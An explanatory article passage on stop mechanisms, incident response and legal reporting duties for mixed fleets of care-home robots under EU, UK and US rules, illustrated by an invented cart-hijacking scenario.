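Robots can instead be designed to move only while they have permission. A transmitter in the building sends a signal every second, and any robot that misses several in a row stops. This works even if an intruder jams the radio, but ordinary interference can also stop the robots. Suppose 1% of signals fail to arrive, again independently. If robots stop after three missed signals in a row, a fleet of twelve running day and night will have about one false stop a day. If they stop after five, the fleet will have about one every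 27 years, but a robot moving at one metre per second will travel two metres further before it reacts. Real failures often come in bursts, so an operator should measure them in the building before choosing the limit.

The Machinery Regulation has a similar requirement for remote-controlled mobile machines, which must stop if no validation signal arrives within a set time. For autonomous mobile machines, it provides for a remote supervisor where relevant. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see its surroundings, directly or through a camera. The machine must not operate unless the supervisory function is active.

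### When a stop endangers someone

An intruder who can send the stop command can cause harm without steering a robot. One robot might halt in a doorway with a pot of hot soup while another freezes with a resident halfway out of a chair. Cutting the power could be worse, because a robot's arms might go limp.

The Machinery Regulation describes a normal stop, after which the machine cuts power to its motors, and an operational stop, after which it keeps the power on and checks that it stays still. The machine must not drop anything it is holding. An emergency stop has to act as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and it may trigger protective movements. A robot that helps people stand could therefore lower the person back into the chair before it stops. If that isn't possible, it should hold its position, with brakes that lock the joints if the power fails and a release that a carer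 can work by hand.

| | Physical button | Local stop | Remote stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | On the robot | On a wall or handset in the building | At the operator's or maker's control centre |
| What it stops | One robot | Every robot in the building or ward | Any connected robot |
| When it fails | Nobody can safely reach the robot | The local radio link fails, unless silence also stops the robots | The server or internet connection fails |
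| Who could misuse it | Anyone beside the robot | Anyone with access to the switch or its radio key | An intruder anywhere |

The local stop button should work without the robot's main software, because an intruder with full control of that software could otherwise disable the button. A remote stop could give each robot up to a minute to put down its load, seat the person it is helping and park. Someone who stole the remote operator's password could then delay tasks such as serving lunch but couldn't freeze a robot in mid-lift. But a compromised robot might keep moving for another minute after a remote stop, so staff in the building need the faster local one.

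Under the Machinery Regulation, releasing an emergency stop may only permit a restart, not cause one. After an intrusion, someone should restart each robot in person, as with Husqvarna's mowers.

### An invented morning in a care home

A care home owns eight delivery carts from maker A and four standing aids from maker B, which help residents out of their chairs. A service company operates all twelve robots. Maker A rents its servers from a cloud provider. One local stop covers both makers' robots, and the contract allows the operator to disconnect any of them without asking first. Maker A's server has the same kind of flaw as DJI's did. It doesn't check whether an account owns the cart it is trying to control.

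| Tuesday | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Intruder | Uses an ordinary customer account to send three carts towards the dining room |
| 07:04 | Operator | Sees the same command on three carts in the same second, from an unknown account, and phones the home |
| 07:06 | Owner | A carer presses the local stop. A cart with a tea urn brakes gently, and a standing aid lowers a resident into her chair before stopping |
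| 07:15 | Owner | Staff check on the residents and serve breakfast by hand |
| 07:30 | Operator | Disconnects the carts from the internet, revokes the keys of the three affected carts and copies the logs |
| 08:00 | Maker A | Confirms that the intruder used a flaw in its server |
| 09:00 | Cloud provider | Saves the server's access records at maker A's request and blocks the intruder's connection |
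| 10:00 | Maker A | Finds that the intruder also watched residents through the carts' cameras, and tells the home |
| 11:00 | Maker B | Finds that its standing aids accepted "corridor clear" messages from the hijacked carts, but sees no intrusion into its own robots |
| 14:00 | Maker A | Adds the missing check to its server and replaces the keys of all its carts, including other customers' |
| 16:00 | Operator | Reinstalls the software on the three carts and tests one in an empty corridor |

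Maker A learned of the exploited flaw at 08:00 on Tuesday. Under EU law, it has to send an early warning by 08:00 on Wednesday, a full notification by 08:00 on Friday and a final report within 14 days of the fix. The home has a separate deadline of 10:00 on Friday to report the camera images, because it learned about them two hours after Maker A learned of the flaw.

The operator returns the carts to service over several days, starting with those that carry laundry. The standing aids stay off until maker B has deleted the false "corridor clear" messages from their memory and the operator has tested them alongside the carts.

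### Reporting duties in the EU

Maker A's deadlines come from the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of the others will apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must report a flaw when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's test on their own robot does not trigger the deadlines.

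Makers also have to report severe security incidents. The first two reports have the same deadlines, but the final report is due within a month, according to the European Commission's guidance page *Cyber Resilience Act*. The maker files each report once, through a platform that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has operated since 11 September, according to the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The report goes to ENISA and to the security response team of the country where the maker has its main establishment. That team passes it to other countries where the product is on sale, unless there are exceptional security reasons to wait.

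The vendor cloud counts as part of the robot if the robot needs it for one of its functions. Maker A therefore can't avoid reporting by arguing that the flaw was only in its server. The law also applies to makers outside the EU that sell there, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper. It generally doesn't cover standalone cloud services, so the cloud provider in the example probably has no duty to report under this law, though its contract or other rules may require it to help.

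The Act excludes medical devices, which have their own rules. If maker B sells its standing aids as medical devices, the home's twelve robots come under two sets of security rules.

Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. Micro and small enterprises can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. This exception matters for robot start-ups, which may have only a few engineers and no one on duty at night.

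The home's own deadline comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Whoever decides why and how personal data are used, here probably the home, has 72 hours to report a breach to the data protection authority. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the EU's member states agreed on 21 October 2026 to seek a 96-hour deadline and to require reports only for high-risk breaches. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports, so the 72-hour deadline still applies for now. Even under the proposed rules, a breach involving footage of care home residents might well count as high-risk and have to be reported.

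### Machinery rules from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, and the Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until then. Some older guides give 14 January, but a correction moved the date, as the consultancy IBF Solutions notes.

The regulation treats an attack on a machine's controls as a safety problem. Where the risks warrant it, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Connecting another device must not lead to a dangerous situation, and a remote control may affect only the machine it is meant for. A server that let one customer drive another customer's cart would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

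Robot vacuums will mostly fall outside the regulation, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that already come under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment. It is less clear whether a household humanoid counts as an appliance. The regulation also excludes machines specially designed for the police, so a purpose-built police patrol robot could be exempt from rules that apply to a hotel robot.

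### Rules in the UK and the United States

The UK's product-security rules have applied since 29 April 2024 and cover consumer products that connect to a network or the internet. They ban universal default passwords and require makers to provide a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will supply security updates. The rules help someone buying a vacuum, but they wouldn't have prevented the DJI flaw. They generally don't cover a cart sold only to businesses.

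In the United States, California has required "reasonable" security features in connected devices since 2020. The main federal measure restricts robots based on where they were made. On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026), the US communications regulator, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models of these devices can't get the authorisation they need for sale unless the Department of War exempts them.

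The rule covers almost any wireless ground robot that can sense its surroundings and weighs more than 2 kg, counting its dock, according to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters*. It therefore applies to robot vacuums, mowers and delivery robots as well as humanoids. Models already authorised can stay on sale, but the FCC can revoke their authorisations, as Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid robots* (2026) notes.

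The ban could eventually make repairs harder. FCC rules normally prohibit even software updates to listed equipment. Fenwick's *FCC bans new foreign produced advanced robotic devices and power inverters* explains that a temporary waiver allows updates to robots authorised before 28 July 2026 until at least 1 January 2029. A hospital that buys such a robot now and expects to use it for five years should ask what will happen to security updates after that date.

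An exemption is also weak evidence that a fleet is secure, because it is based on the risk from a product or product family, not on how that product behaves alongside another maker's robots. Applicants must describe their ownership and supply chains and present a plan for moving production to the United States, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*. The first exemptions went to the Swedish mower maker Husqvarna and the Indian warehouse-robot maker ANSCER in September 2026. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists later ones, including a floor cleaner from the Californian company Matic.

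### Who answers for robots from different makers

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to covering a mixed fleet. Under the regulation, machines arranged and controlled to work as a single whole count as one machine. If machines are designed to work together, the stop controls of one must also be able to stop the others when it could be dangerous for them to keep running.

Whether this applies to the care home depends on how the robots are connected. If a shared planner coordinates all twelve, they might count as one machine. Whoever combined them could then be its manufacturer, because the regulation's definition includes anyone who makes a machine for their own use. If the carts and standing aids only pass each other in corridors, each maker is probably responsible only for its own product. The home or its operator should get legal advice before connecting the two makers' systems.

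None of these laws specifies what a standing aid should do when a hijacked cart sends it a false "corridor clear" message with a valid signature. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to prevent danger from connected devices, but it doesn't explain how to weigh one robot's message against another's. The Cyber Resilience Act clearly requires maker A to report its exploited flaw. It is less clear whether maker B has anything to report, since its robots accepted messages they were designed to accept. The UK rules and the FCC's list also apply to individual products.

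The home can close part of this gap by contract. The contract should make one party, probably the operator, responsible for the whole fleet and allow it to disconnect either maker's robots. It should also require both makers to warn the operator before changing the messages their robots send or accept. The operator should test the shared stop with all twelve robots before they start work and after every major update, using a full tea urn and a weighted dummy in place of a resident.
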